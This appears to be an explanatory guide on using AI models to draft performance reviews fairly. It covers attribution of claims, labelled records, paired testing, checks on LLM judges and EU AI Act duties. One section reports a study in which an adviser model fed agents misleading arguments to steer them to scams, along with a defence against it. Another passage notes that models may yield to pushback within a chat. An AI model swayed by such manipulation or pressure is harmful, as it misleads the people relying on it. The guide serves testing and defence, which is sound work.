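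If Dana rated Priya poorly because Priya had objected about the code, the rating would be retaliation, which is more serious than the missing credit. Lucas' memo says that employers may not punish someone for making a discrimination complaint in good faith, and that the protection also covers accused employees who cooperate with an investigation. Priya's complaint may fall outside those laws, since it concerns credit and she hasn't alleged discrimination. Her employer's policy or other laws may still protect her.

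A drafting model could also contribute to unintended retaliation. If Priya's complaint is among the documents the model later uses to draft her own review, the draft may describe her as "difficult to work with" or in need of "better relationships with colleagues". The company should keep the complaint out of those documents. Any feedback Dana gives about Priya after learning of the complaint needs a new entry in the stakes table, because Dana now has a reason to make Priya look unreliable.

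Dana might also file her own complaint, for example that Priya obstructed the migration. The timing would be a reason for caution, but it wouldn't prove the claim false. Both complaints could be true, but a model that looks for one coherent story may wrongly assume that only one can be. Each needs its own evidence. If someone suggests that either complaint is malicious, Acas advises investigators to consider the evidence but usually to give the complainant the benefit of the doubt.

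### Priya's complaint, taken apart

Before anyone drafts a paragraph about the complaint, the manager should divide it into four parts.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allegation | Priya says that Dana took credit for her work. She doesn't say where or when. |
| Response | None yet, because nobody has asked Dana. |
| Record | Priya submitted most of the code changes in the final weeks. Dana opened the project and assigned its tasks. |
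| Gap | Whether Dana ever presented Priya's code as her own. |

The second row keeps a model from presenting Dana's self-evaluation, which says that she led the migration, as her answer to Priya. Dana wrote it without having seen the complaint, so she was neither admitting nor denying anything in it. She has to see the allegation in enough detail to reply. For the same reason, Acas recommends avoiding anonymous witness statements except where a witness has a genuine fear of reprisals.

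The third row supports only part of what Priya says. The log shows that she did a lot of the work, but not that Dana took credit for it, because it contains no statement by Dana about who wrote the code. Writing "the log supports Priya's complaint" would therefore claim too much.

The manager's next step is to ask Priya where Dana took the credit. Suppose she points to the completion report that Dana sent to senior managers when the new system went live. If the report describes the final code as Dana's work, Priya is right about what Dana claimed. If it names Priya as the author, Priya is wrong about that document. If it says only that "we delivered the migration", the dispute is about whether Dana should have named her, which is a matter of judgment. The manager should get the report from the recipients' email rather than from Dana, who could have edited her copy.

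If Priya instead says it happened in a meeting, there may be no document. Somebody would have to ask the people who were there, and the model can only list their names.

### When the complaint should leave the review

Acas' *Step 1* says that an employer should investigate a possible disciplinary or grievance issue, though the employer can look for an informal solution at any stage. For a performance review, the drafter can ask what would follow if the allegation were true. If Dana just forgot to thank Priya, the manager can give her feedback about sharing credit. If Dana knowingly claimed Priya's code as her own to win a promotion, that could be misconduct, which shouldn't be decided in a review.

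Any complaint that alleges harassment, discrimination, threats or retaliation should go straight to an investigator, as should any complaint that involves the manager assembling the file. An investigator can question witnesses and go back to them when their accounts differ. Under Acas' *Step 4*, an employee facing a disciplinary investigation should also receive a copy of the written evidence. The panel and its drafting model have no comparable process.

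The company then has to decide whether to go ahead with Dana's promotion. Lucas told federal agencies not to withhold or delay a promotion because of a discrimination complaint against the employee unless there is a finding based on objective and credible evidence. That instruction doesn't bind Dana's employer, but the reason for it still applies, since otherwise anyone could block a rival by complaining. Going ahead is also risky, because Dana could become Priya's team lead before anyone knows whether the complaint is true.

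A short delay is often enough. Acas' *Step 3* notes that gathering evidence may take only a day in a simple case but can take several weeks in a complicated one. The company could easily read the completion report and hear Dana's reply before the panel meets. If the investigation will take longer, the assessment should include what the log establishes about both women's work and leave out the unresolved allegation. The company can still protect Priya in the meantime by having someone other than Dana write her next rating.

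## Writing the draft so that claims stay attached to their sources

Even if an investigator takes over Priya's complaint, the panel still needs an assessment of Dana's year. The manager has to decide whether to ask the drafting model to report who said what, weigh the claims, or also recommend a rating.

| Task | What the draft might contain |
|---|---|
| Report | "Dana writes that she led the migration and settled the team's disputes." |
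| Weigh | "The log confirms that Dana assigned the tasks. Only her own account covers the disputes." |
| Recommend | "Dana exceeded expectations and is ready to lead a team." |

Reporting who said what leaves the judgment to the people who have to answer for it. It also depends less on the model's ability to allow for motives, which was poor in long texts such as the sponsored videos. And it helps Dana respond, because if a sentence names who made a claim, she can point out what is wrong with it.

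But no report is neutral. To condense a 3,000-word file into a 400-word draft, the model has to leave out most of what people wrote. If it keeps Omar's remark that Dana was hard to reach and drops the developer's account of the outage, it has already given Omar's remark more weight. A manager who asks for "just the facts" still gets a draft that weighs the testimony, and can't see where the weighing happened.

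That is one reason to have the model weigh claims openly. The model has also read the whole file, while a panel member with only ten minutes may never compare Dana's self-evaluation with the log. People in the coin-jar experiment discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the bias, so a panel given only a list of who said what could also trust biased claims too much.

If the model discounts testimony without noting it in the draft, nobody can challenge that decision. Suppose it gives Lena's praise no weight because she is Dana's friend, and leaves it out. The panel won't know that Lena praised Dana, and Dana won't know to point out that Lena attended every planning meeting.

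Ratings save the most time, one model can apply the same standard to everyone, and employers can compare groups more easily with numbers than with paragraphs. But a rating doesn't show where the model discounted someone's testimony. If the model gives Dana 3 out of 5, she can't tell whether it relied on Omar's account, ignored Lena's or misread the log.

The best report for Dana's panel weighs the testimony only to a limited extent and shows how it does so. The draft should identify who made each claim, give the evidence for and against it, list the claims it leaves out, and include no rating. The sources' stakes stay in a separate record that the panel can consult.

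### What developers want from their models

The developers' published rules are general, so applying them to performance reviews takes some inference. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They use "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as the business that deploys it and the person using it. Third parties are not principals, but their interests still count.

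In Dana's case, the company and her manager would presumably be the principals, and the four people who gave testimony would be third parties. If Omar ended his feedback with "please make clear that she isn't ready to lead", Claude should treat this as something Omar wrote, not as an instruction. It should also give weight to Dana's interest in a fair account, although she isn't the one asking. When Dana asks Claude to improve her self-evaluation, however, she is the user.

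Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It is debatable how far this covers every overconfident sentence in a review that a manager will sign, since the review isn't quite Claude's own statement. But a draft that presents what Dana said as established fact could easily mislead the manager who asked for it.

Some of their other standards are easier to apply. They don't want Claude to water down a task without telling the user, which suggests that a model should say so when it leaves out a complaint. They also object to unnecessary caveats, so adding "though this remains unverified" to every sentence would be a poor way to be careful. And they don't want Claude to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people, which is a reason not to state Priya's allegation as fact.

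OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) reports that an August update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. A manager's request for "a paragraph on how Dana's leadership saved the migration" contains an unsupported premise, because nothing in the file shows that it did. It would be sensible for the model to point this out before writing anything. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a further revision on 29 October, so an employer that relies on the Model Spec should read the latest text.

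These documents describe what the developers intend. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, so an employer still needs its own instructions about attribution.

### How a claim loses its source

Attribution loss happens when a rewrite keeps a claim but drops who said it or how sure they were. "Omar says Dana was hard to reach" becomes "Dana was hard to reach". The model hasn't invented anything, and a reader who compares the draft with the file will find the claim there.

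Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, studied this problem in memory systems, which store short notes from conversations for an AI to use later. In one test, a widely available system called mem0 received a rumour that Alice had administrator access after a reorganisation. It stored as fact that she had become an administrator around late July or early August 2026, although nobody had mentioned that date.

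How often misleading memories have lost a doubt, a source or a similar limit on the claim seems to depend on the material. Kwon had a model extract memories from old business emails and judged 29 of those he checked to be misleading. Only two of the 29 (7%) had lost this kind of information. The other 27 contained false or unsupported claims. One described two people as colleagues in logistics because an email had asked both of them whether logistics could build a report. Of 20 misleading memories from conversations, 11 (55%) had lost this kind of information.

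Both percentages are shares of the misleading memories, although Kwon's follow-up paper describes them as shares of all stored memories. The conversations were artificial and designed to contain hearsay, so 55% is probably higher than the share in ordinary conversation. Kwon did all the labelling himself, and when he relabelled 40 of the memories from the emails without seeing his first answers, he gave 70% of them the same label.

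Peer feedback is full of remarks that people have heard from others, so a draft of a review may lose track of who originally said what. But the emails show that a draft can also name a source for every claim and still attribute to Omar something he never wrote.

An ordinary accuracy check can miss that a claim has lost its source, because the claim itself is still there. Kwon gave two Claude models pairs of texts, each a source and the memory a system had stored from it, and asked whether the memory would mislead a later reader. Of 20 misleading memories, Haiku 4.5 missed 14 and Sonnet 5 missed 10. Their explanations often noted that the memory had kept the core fact. Writing the source into the material in a form that is hard to lose is safer than relying on such a check.

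### Labels, brackets and full sentences

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested which form survives best. He wrote 60 claims on subjects such as projects, medicine and scheduling, each with a source and a degree of doubt. Every claim appeared in two versions with the same content. For Omar's remark, they would look roughly like this:

- **Bracketed aside:** Dana was hard to reach (per Omar; unconfirmed).
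- **Labelled fields:** Dana was hard to reach. SOURCE: Omar. CERTAINTY: unconfirmed.

Kwon mixed each claim with seven unrelated notes and told a model to summarize all eight in at most 25 words, or at most 12 in other trials. A second model, given only the summary, classified the claim as presented as fact, presented with some qualification, or left out. The table shows how often the summaries kept the qualification.

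| Test | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

With Haiku, labels did better on 37 of the original claims and worse on two. With Sonnet, they did better on 30 and worse on eight. Kwon committed to a prediction before running the test with new claims, so he is unlikely to have chosen examples that suited labels.

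Some failures were harmless because the model dropped the whole claim. It was more serious when the model kept the claim but dropped the doubt. With Haiku and the 25-word limit, this happened to 28% of the bracketed claims and 11% of the labelled ones.

A review doesn't normally condense eight notes into 25 words, and labels had only a small advantage when Kwon allowed more words. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a full-page assessment would lose its sources. They are more relevant when the assessment is later shortened. If human resources condenses Dana's page into two lines for a pay meeting, and someone turns those lines into a single entry on a list of candidates, the compression becomes nearly as severe as Kwon's.

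To find out why labels helped, Kwon tried other ways of writing the same information. Padding the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence did not help either model, so the labels' extra length wasn't the reason. Full sentences such as "This came from Omar. It is unconfirmed." beat brackets by about 19 percentage points with Haiku and 13 with Sonnet. He found no clear difference between full sentences and labels, though the results were too imprecise to show that they work equally well.

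The record behind the draft can use labelled fields, but few people want to read a performance review written that way. The draft itself can name the source in a full sentence, such as "Omar writes that Dana was hard to reach," and should avoid putting "(Omar)" after the claim.

The form may also matter when someone restores a lost doubt. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model repair eight notes that had lost their qualifications. The repairs did not change the automatic checker's final verdict on any of them. But when he read the notes by hand, the restored doubt had survived compression in three of the four notes where the model had written it as a labelled line, and in none of the four where it had used brackets. Eight notes are too few to prove much, but they gave him the idea for the larger experiment.

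The experiment used only two models, both from Anthropic and about a year old. The judge was a Claude model too, although it agreed with Kwon's reading on 43 of 50 results. An employer can easily repeat the comparison with its own model and a few invented reviews.

### When the sources disagree

Labels worked worst when sources contradicted each other, which is where a review most needs them. Seven of Kwon's 60 claims had such sources, and for these the advantage of labels was about 12 percentage points with Haiku and practically zero with Sonnet. Seven claims are too few for a firm conclusion, but the individual failures suggest the same problem, since three of the six claims on which labels did worst involved a conflict.

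In one of them, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin. The form had only one source field, so both versions had to be crammed into one phrase. A record of Dana's availability would have the same problem if its only source entry were "Omar says no, a developer says yes".

The obvious solution is to give each speaker a separate entry and link entries about the same question. Kwon suggests making room for more than one source but hasn't tested the idea. Separate entries also help in reviews because Omar and the developer have different stakes and saw different things.

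### How much difference "someone said" makes

Keeping the source in the text helps only if the reader takes it into account, and that reader may be another model, for example when a panel member asks a chatbot to summarise the draft. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much a model's belief changes when it receives information as a report.

The models read a one-line description of a scene and estimated the probability that a statement about it was true. In a separate conversation, they received the same description with an added sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang ran the test on 15 combinations of model and settings, with 120 or 240 scenes for each.

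In all 15 combinations, information the model had "learned" moved the estimates in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the same information moved the estimates less when "someone said" it, by between 2.0 and 8.9 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates, for example, moved 25.3 points when it had "learned" the information and 19.9 when "someone said" it. The other two combinations, with gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, showed no reliable difference.

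Most of these models do respond to attribution, so dropping it from a draft would probably make a model that reads the draft later more confident. But the results can't show whether the models respond by the right amount, because Jhang had no human answers or correct probabilities to compare them with. Part of the gap also comes from the word "learned," which suggests that the information is true.

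In the seven combinations where Jhang first checked, adding "someone said" also made estimates more likely to move in the wrong direction, so the models weren't simply giving reports less weight. For OLMo 2, a small open model, the share of estimates that moved the wrong way rose from 16% to 22%. In a scene about two college football players, a Gemma model's estimate fell from 80% to 0% when given the fact that the players were all ten years old, but rose to 100% when given only that someone said so. The model may have dismissed the remark as absurd, which is reasonable, but the remark shouldn't have raised its estimate.

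"Someone" is also a very different source from Omar, who has a name, a stake and first-hand knowledge. In the 13 combinations with a clear effect, reporting reduced the movement by roughly a tenth to a little over a third. In the earlier illustration, Dana's stake made her word count for a quarter as much as a neutral colleague's. That figure was invented, so it doesn't prove that the models discount too little, but it shows why "Dana says" may not be enough and why the panel also needs to know about her stake and whether anyone else supports the claim.

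### A record for every important claim

Before the model writes any prose, it can fill in a record for each claim that could affect the decision. The manager then checks the entries against the originals. Six fields cover what the panel needs:

- **Claim:** what the person said, as close to their own words as possible, including any "I think".
- **Author:** who said it.
- **Stake:** the author's entry in the stakes table.
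- **Basis:** whether the author saw it, heard about it or inferred it.
- **Corroboration:** independent support or contradiction, or what could provide it.
- **Response:** what the person affected said when someone showed them the claim.

Three entries for Dana's file would look like this.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | She led the migration | Dana was hard to reach when things broke | Dana answered every call during the outage |
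| Author | Dana | Omar | A developer |
| Stake | Applicant for the post | Applicant for the same post | None on record |
| Basis | Her own work | His own attempts to reach her, with no dates | On the outage call |
| Corroboration | Log: she opened the project and assigned its tasks. Nothing on who designed the plan. | None independent. The manager's remark came from Omar, and the tester's has no known origin. | None yet. Call records would help. |
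| Response | Nobody has asked Priya | Nobody has asked Dana | Nobody has asked Omar |

Entries 2 and 3 concern the same question, so the record should link them. They don't necessarily conflict, because Omar may be describing other days.

The last row shows that the manager still has to ask Dana for her response. That gap is obvious in a table but easy to overlook in prose. Recording it also stops the model from treating her silence as agreement.

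Software can check that every field has an entry, but not that the entry is right. If the model wrongly enters "saw it" for the tester's remark, the form will still pass the check. In another pilot, Kwon had a model use a similar four-field form for ten notes. The model filled in every field, and the number of memories that kept their qualifications rose from three to seven. Ten notes are too few to rely on, but the result suggests that models can use the format.

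Keeping a record for every sentence would take longer than writing the review by hand, so the manager can limit it to claims that would change the decision if false. In Dana's case, there are probably fewer than ten of these.

### A bad paragraph and a better one

Without such a record, a drafting model might produce this:

> Dana successfully led the demanding billing migration and held the team together. Several colleagues found her hard to reach at critical moments, and credit for the final code was not fully shared. With stronger communication, she will be ready to lead a team.

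It sounds balanced, and almost every phrase in it has some basis in the file. The table shows what went wrong.

| Phrase | Problem |
|---|---|
| "successfully led" | "Led" is Dana's own claim, and nobody in the file wrote "successfully". |
| "held the team together" | This is Lena's praise without her name. She wrote "the project", not "the team", and gave no examples. |
| "Several colleagues found her hard to reach" | Omar is the only known observer, and the developer's account is missing. |
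| "at critical moments" | Omar wrote "when things broke", which could include minor faults. |
| "credit for the final code was not fully shared" | An unresolved allegation appears as fact, with no accuser and no response. |
| "she will be ready to lead a team" | This is a recommendation, and the panel has to make that decision. |

A better version stays close to the record:

> The project log shows that Dana opened the billing migration and assigned its tasks, and that Priya submitted most of the code changes in the final weeks. Dana writes that she led the migration. The log does not show who designed the plan. Lena writes that Dana held the project together, but gives no examples. Omar writes that the migration ran late and that Dana was hard to reach when things broke, but gives no dates. A developer who was on the outage call writes that Dana answered every call during the outage. Before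 the panel meets, the manager should compare the planned and actual finish dates, find out who designed the plan, and ask Omar when he tried to reach Dana. This draft leaves out one matter that the company is handling separately.

The new version states as fact only what the log records and attributes everything else in a full sentence. It doesn't mention anyone's stake, which is in the record, and it doesn't repeat Priya's allegation while the investigation is open. The panel learns from the last sentence that something is missing, but not what. If even that would prejudice the panel, the manager can keep the note with the record.

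The draft deliberately uses the neutral verb "writes" for everyone. If Dana "explains", Omar "complains" and Priya "claims", the wording suggests to the panel whom to believe. The draft can express doubt by naming what is missing, such as dates or examples, which the person who gave the testimony can then supply.

The better version is about three times as long, and some managers will find it tiresome. They can shorten it by removing claims that don't affect the decision, but they shouldn't merge several people's accounts into "colleagues felt" or cut the names.

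Dana may receive a different version from the panel's. If the company promises confidentiality for peer feedback, her version can say "one colleague writes" instead of "Omar writes". Dana may still guess who it is, but she will know that the criticism came from one person and can answer it. "Feedback suggests" would hide Omar's identity a little better, but it would make his opinion look like a general one.

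Claims should also stay attached to their sources when someone shortens the assessment. If a one-line summary has no room for "according to Omar", the person writing it should leave out "hard to reach" too.

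## Testing the system and correcting it

A drafting model that writes one careful paragraph about Dana may still handle the next employee's file less carefully, so an employer has to test its own system on files like those it will receive.

A performance review has no answer key, but a tester can still check the system with a paired test, which means running it twice on files that differ in one respect and seeing whether the output changes. The tester only needs to know whether that difference should affect the review.

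### Five changes to one file

The files should be invented, so that no real complaint ends up in a test and the tester knows exactly who saw what. The table uses Dana's case.

| Change to the file | What should change in the draft | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Move "Dana settled the team's disputes" from her self-evaluation to the feedback of a colleague with no stake | The name, and whether the draft asks for confirmation | Every other claim |
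| Add Lena's friendship with Dana to the stakes table, or remove it | Whether the draft asks for confirmation of Lena's praise | The report of what Lena wrote, with no hint about her honesty |
| Rewrite Dana's self-evaluation in plain words | Any words the draft quotes from it | Which claims appear, and how certain they sound |
| Have a colleague repeat Omar's remark second-hand | At most, a note that someone repeated it | The number of people who observed the problem |
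| Reverse the order of the documents | Nothing | Everything |

The first two tests matter because a system that ignored who wrote the testimony and what they had at stake could easily pass the other three. Testers can add other versions, such as giving Priya a man's name or Omar a more impressive job title. Neither change should affect anything else in the draft.

Each version has to change only one thing. If the plain self-evaluation also leaves out a date, it is reasonable for the resulting draft to differ, so someone other than the person who rewrote the self-evaluation should check that both versions contain the same facts.

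### Separating an effect from noise

Language models can produce different drafts from the same file. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites research that found accuracy varying by up to 15% between identical runs, even with settings meant to make the output as predictable as possible. To get a baseline, a tester therefore needs to run each unchanged file twice and count how often the results differ.

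Suppose a company invents 100 files and follows one claim in each test. A reader who doesn't know which version produced a draft records whether it states the claim as fact, attributes it, attributes it and asks for confirmation, or leaves it out. The results might look like this (all the numbers are illustrative):

| Change to the file | Files in which the treatment of the claim changed | Should it change? |
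|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 12 of 100 | No |
| Documents in reverse order | 14 | No |
| Self-evaluation rewritten plainly | 17 | No |
| Omar's remark repeated second-hand | 31 | No |
| Dana's claim moved to a neutral colleague | 38 | Yes |
| Lena's friendship declared | 13 | Yes |

For simplicity, the table has one baseline, but each claim should have its own, because some claims vary more than others.

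Reversing the order produced changes 2 points above the baseline, and rewriting the self-evaluation produced changes 5 points above it. With 100 files, chance alone could easily produce differences that small. Repeating Omar's remark produced changes 19 points above the baseline, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the system almost certainly responds to repetition. With only 20 files, the margin would have been about 25 points, and the company could have missed the problem.

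The last row shows the opposite failure. Declaring Lena's friendship made almost no difference, so the model is probably not using the stakes table, though it does distinguish Dana's own claims from a colleague's.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If 27 of the 31 changes made Omar's criticism look better supported, the repetition is biasing drafts against Dana. If about half the changes went each way, the average effect would be near zero, but individual employees would still get different reviews for no good reason.

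Even the baseline of 12 is a problem, because for about one employee in eight, the description of an important claim would depend on chance. The company can produce two or three drafts of each real assessment and have the manager check any claims the drafts describe differently.

### Checking the automated judge

These six comparisons produce hundreds of drafts, and a company may want an LLM judge to read them. Shergadwala, of the human resources software company Workday, tested how consistent such judges are. Four models wrote 200 performance reviews from 50 invented employee profiles. The same four then answered yes-or-no questions about every review, 90 times each, and gave a reason for each answer.

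The repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often didn't. For some of the questions, the table shows the average share of runs in which a judge gave its most common reason.

| Question about the review | Share of runs with the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Is it 200 words or fewer? | 19% |
| Does it avoid absolute terms? | 47% |
| Is the tone constructive? | 71% |
| Does it include at least two project examples? | 96% |
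| Does it state a strength word for word? | 98% |

On the first question, a judge might pass the same review every time while counting 185 words in one run and 192 in another. The verdict could still be right, but the judge can't have reached it by counting correctly both times. The lower figures for tone are weaker evidence of a fault, because two different examples can both show that a review is constructive. Shergadwala measured consistency, not accuracy, and used models from 2025 or earlier.

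A judge that answers "yes, every claim has a source" 90 times in a row might be approving everything. The company can check by planting errors, such as changing "Omar writes that Dana was hard to reach" to "Dana was hard to reach", and counting how many the judge catches. The two Claude models in Kwon's test missed at least half of the misleading memories he gave them, so a poor result would not be surprising.

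Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can check. A short program can count words, confirm that a quotation appears in the source, and flag phrases such as "several colleagues". It can't determine whether a sentence implies that Dana took credit for Priya's work, so a person or an LLM judge has to check that.

### How much bad advice can sway an agent

When testing reveals a problem, the obvious fix is to warn the model. The October 2026 version of *Under the Influence* compares a warning with a more thorough remedy and measures the harm each does when the advice is good.

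The researchers tested six models: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Each worked as an agent, choosing actions to reach a goal. One task was to find a safe download for a video game among websites that included real scams and viruses. Another was to choose the best of four online listings, one of which was a scam. The third was to choose which of four code changes would repair a security flaw.

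A separate model, GPT-5, which had the right answer, sent the agent a short suggestion before each action. In the helpful version, the suggestion gave arguments for that answer, and in the misleading version, it gave arguments against it or for a bad alternative. The agent had no information about the suggestion except that it came from an outside adviser.

Without advice, the agents solved 71.2% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this to 91.1%, and misleading advice lowered it to 30.6%. Skill at the task gave little protection, since a model's score without advice did not correlate significantly with its score with misleading advice.

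The agents could often recognise the bad options, so the researchers blame excessive trust. When asked to rate the adviser's recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the agents gave misleading recommendations an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54.

### Judging the action without the argument

The remedy keeps the adviser's argument away from the part of the system that evaluates the action. It has three queries, each in its own conversation:

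1. One query reads the advice and reports only which action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
3. A third chooses the best action without seeing the advice or the rating.

The system then updates its trust in the adviser, *t*, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. If *v* is the rating, the probability that the adviser is helpful follows from Bayes' rule:

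h = (1 + v) / 2

p = h × t / [h × t + (1 − h) × (1 − t)]

The system moves only part of the way from its old trust to *p*:

new t = t + α × |v| × (p − t)

The step size, α, was 0.5 in the experiments. The term |v| is the rating without its sign, so a mild rating changes trust less than an extreme one.

Suppose the rating is −0.6. Then h is 0.2 and p is also 0.2, because trust started at 0.5. The new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5), or 0.41.

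If the adviser's action differs from the one the model chose alone, the system compares this trust with the model's estimated success rate without advice. If the model solves 70% of such tasks alone, its success rate of 0.70 is higher than the trust value of 0.41, so the system keeps the model's choice.

| Change in tasks solved, in percentage points | Misleading advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
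| Warning | +18.1 | −15.6 |
| Separate judgment | +36.4 | −17.2 |

The agent was warned that the suggestion could be helpful or manipulative, and told to follow it only if it seemed correct. The warning recovered less than half of the performance lost to misleading advice, and removed nearly all the benefit of good advice. This fits the modest effect of the reminder that Wu and colleagues tested on sponsored videos. On the coding task, the warning raised the success rate by only 0.8 points, which could be chance, while the remedy raised it by 22.5 points.

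But the remedy also removed most of the benefit of good advice, which had raised the share of tasks solved by almost 20 points and now raised it by less than 3. With the remedy, the agents solved 66.9% of tasks when misled and 73.9% when well advised, both close to the 71.2% they solved alone, so they were mostly ignoring the adviser.

The formula helps explain this, because a nearly perfect rating of 0.9 raises trust from 0.5 to only 0.70, so a model that usually solves 71% of the tasks would still keep its own answer. The researchers also tried a lower fixed value of 0.5 for the model's own ability. With that value, the agents accepted slightly more good advice (75.6% solved) but were easier to mislead (53.1%).

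The evidence comes from only four web tasks, ten sets of listings and ten coding problems, so results for a single model on a single task are very uncertain. In an additional test with ten box-pushing puzzles, the warning protected the agents better than the remedy. The remedy depends on the models recognising bad moves, and they were worse at this in the puzzles.

Workplace testimony is also quite different from this advice. Every task had a right answer, and the agents could check the listings or the code themselves, but a model can't use Dana's file to check who settled the team's disputes. Dana may also sincerely believe what she writes, while the misleading adviser had instructions to steer the agent wrong.

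### Reading the records before the self-evaluation

Most employers can't retrain a model, as Schuster and colleagues did to reduce the effect of repetition, but they can control what it reads and when. The part of the remedy worth borrowing is the separation. The model can report what the records show before it sees how Dana describes her work:

1. In one conversation, the model receives the project log and a list of questions, such as who assigned the tasks and who designed the plan. It answers each from the log, or writes that the log doesn't say.
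2. In another, it lists the claims in the testimony and who made them, without judging them.
3. In a third, it receives both lists and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by the records.
4. The manager checks the comparison against the originals, and the model drafts from the corrected version.

In Dana's case, the first conversation would produce "Dana assigned the tasks" and "The log does not record who designed the plan". Her description of herself as the leader can't influence either answer because the model hasn't read it yet.

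The trust score used in the agent version should not be carried over to reviews. In the agent version, a bad suggestion makes the system trust the adviser's next one less. In a review, a wrong date in Dana's self-evaluation would then count against her claim about the disputes, even though the date could be an honest mistake. Over a long file, the system would in effect build a hidden credibility rating for everyone who wrote in it.

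A claim the records don't cover must not count against Dana either, since much good work leaves no trace. (The formula gets this right, because a rating of 0 leaves trust unchanged.)

This design extrapolates from shopping and coding, so the company should test it against its existing method on the same files. For each method, it would measure how much more often drafts change when the self-evaluation is rewritten plainly than when the method is rerun on identical input. It also needs files in which the self-evaluation contains a true and important fact that the log lacks. If the existing method keeps that fact in 90 of 100 drafts and the new one keeps it in only 60 (illustrative numbers again), the company has reduced the influence of style by discarding evidence.

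Any repair can cause a new fault in this way, so all the paired tests should run again after each change, on files nobody used while designing the repair. They should also run again when the supplier replaces the model.

### Whether managers catch the errors that remain

A manager who reads every draft may still defer to the AI. Carrier Management described experiments on such deference, but they covered work with AI in general, so their results can't be used to predict how many errors a manager would miss in a performance review.

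A company can measure this by planting errors in practice drafts. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that managers know some drafts contain errors but not which ones, and they catch 8 of 20. If the system makes such an error in 10% of its real drafts, and managers miss 60% of them, about 6% of the finished assessments would still contain one. The true figure might be higher, because people probably read more carefully during an exercise than during real reviews.

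Access to the sources is likely to help, but only if it is quick. Each important claim should link to the exact passage it came from, so the manager can see within seconds that "several colleagues" was only Omar. A folder with the whole file gives the same access, but a manager with twelve reviews to finish may never open it. The company can run the exercise with and without links to see how much difference they make.

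Managers can also keep their judgment separate from the draft, as the agents kept theirs separate from the advice. Before reading it, the manager would spend a few minutes writing down the two or three things that matter most about Dana's year and what they observed firsthand. If the draft leaves out something on that list, the manager has a reason to ask why. These notes belong in the record too, under the manager's name.

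The person who checks a draft needs enough time and authority to reject it. If the company counts how many reviews each manager approves per hour, it encourages them to accept whatever the model wrote.

### The right of reply

Dana may spot some errors better than any reviewer, because she knows which calls she answered and who was in the meetings. She should see the claims that could affect the decision before the panel meets, with enough detail to answer them and enough time to find records. "Communication could be stronger" is too vague to answer, but she could produce her call history if the draft said, "One colleague writes that you were hard to reach when things broke, but gives no dates."

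Her reply is testimony from an interested party, so the AI should weigh it like the rest. The reply goes into the record beside the claim it answers, but doesn't give her the right to rewrite the draft. The account of her availability should change if she sends call records, but if she writes only that the criticism is unfair, the draft should report that she disputes it.

In another paired test, the tester gives the system the same file twice, once with an employee's reply that contains evidence and once with an equally long reply that only objects. If the system softens its criticism equally in both cases, it is responding to the complaint and not to the evidence, which would favour employees who are comfortable arguing with their manager. The manager should add the reply to the file and start a new conversation, because a model may give way more readily within the same chat.

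People who gave feedback may need a chance to reply as well. If Dana's call records contradict Omar, the manager should ask him which day he meant before concluding that he was wrong.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended to evaluate workers' performance or make decisions about promotion. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same new date.

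According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The draft, published for consultation in May, gives AI-generated appraisals that go directly into employee files as an example of evaluating performance.

A tool that weighs the testimony about Dana would probably be high-risk under the Act, even if it never gave her a rating. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, and a company might argue that a draft is preparatory. But according to the European Commission, the exemption can cover software that sorts documents into fixed folders, not a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that does profiling, meaning automated processing of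 personal data to evaluate things such as someone's performance at work.

Whether the high-risk rules apply could depend on timing. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a writing assistant that tidies promotion reports after the decisions are final as a system outside those rules, but Dana's draft reaches the panel before the panel decides. The firm also points out that the Act can apply to companies outside the EU if they use the system's output inside the EU.

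Several of the coming duties resemble checks a careful employer would want anyway. Article 14 requires a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system. The amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, does not change either article.

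Article 86, as adopted in 2024, also lets people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This is narrower than a right of reply because it comes after the decision. If Dana's company wants her to be able to correct the draft first, it shouldn't rely on Article 86.

Companies must already take measures to help their staff understand the AI systems they use, taking into account the people those systems affect. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. An exercise in which managers look for planted errors would be a sensible part of staff training.

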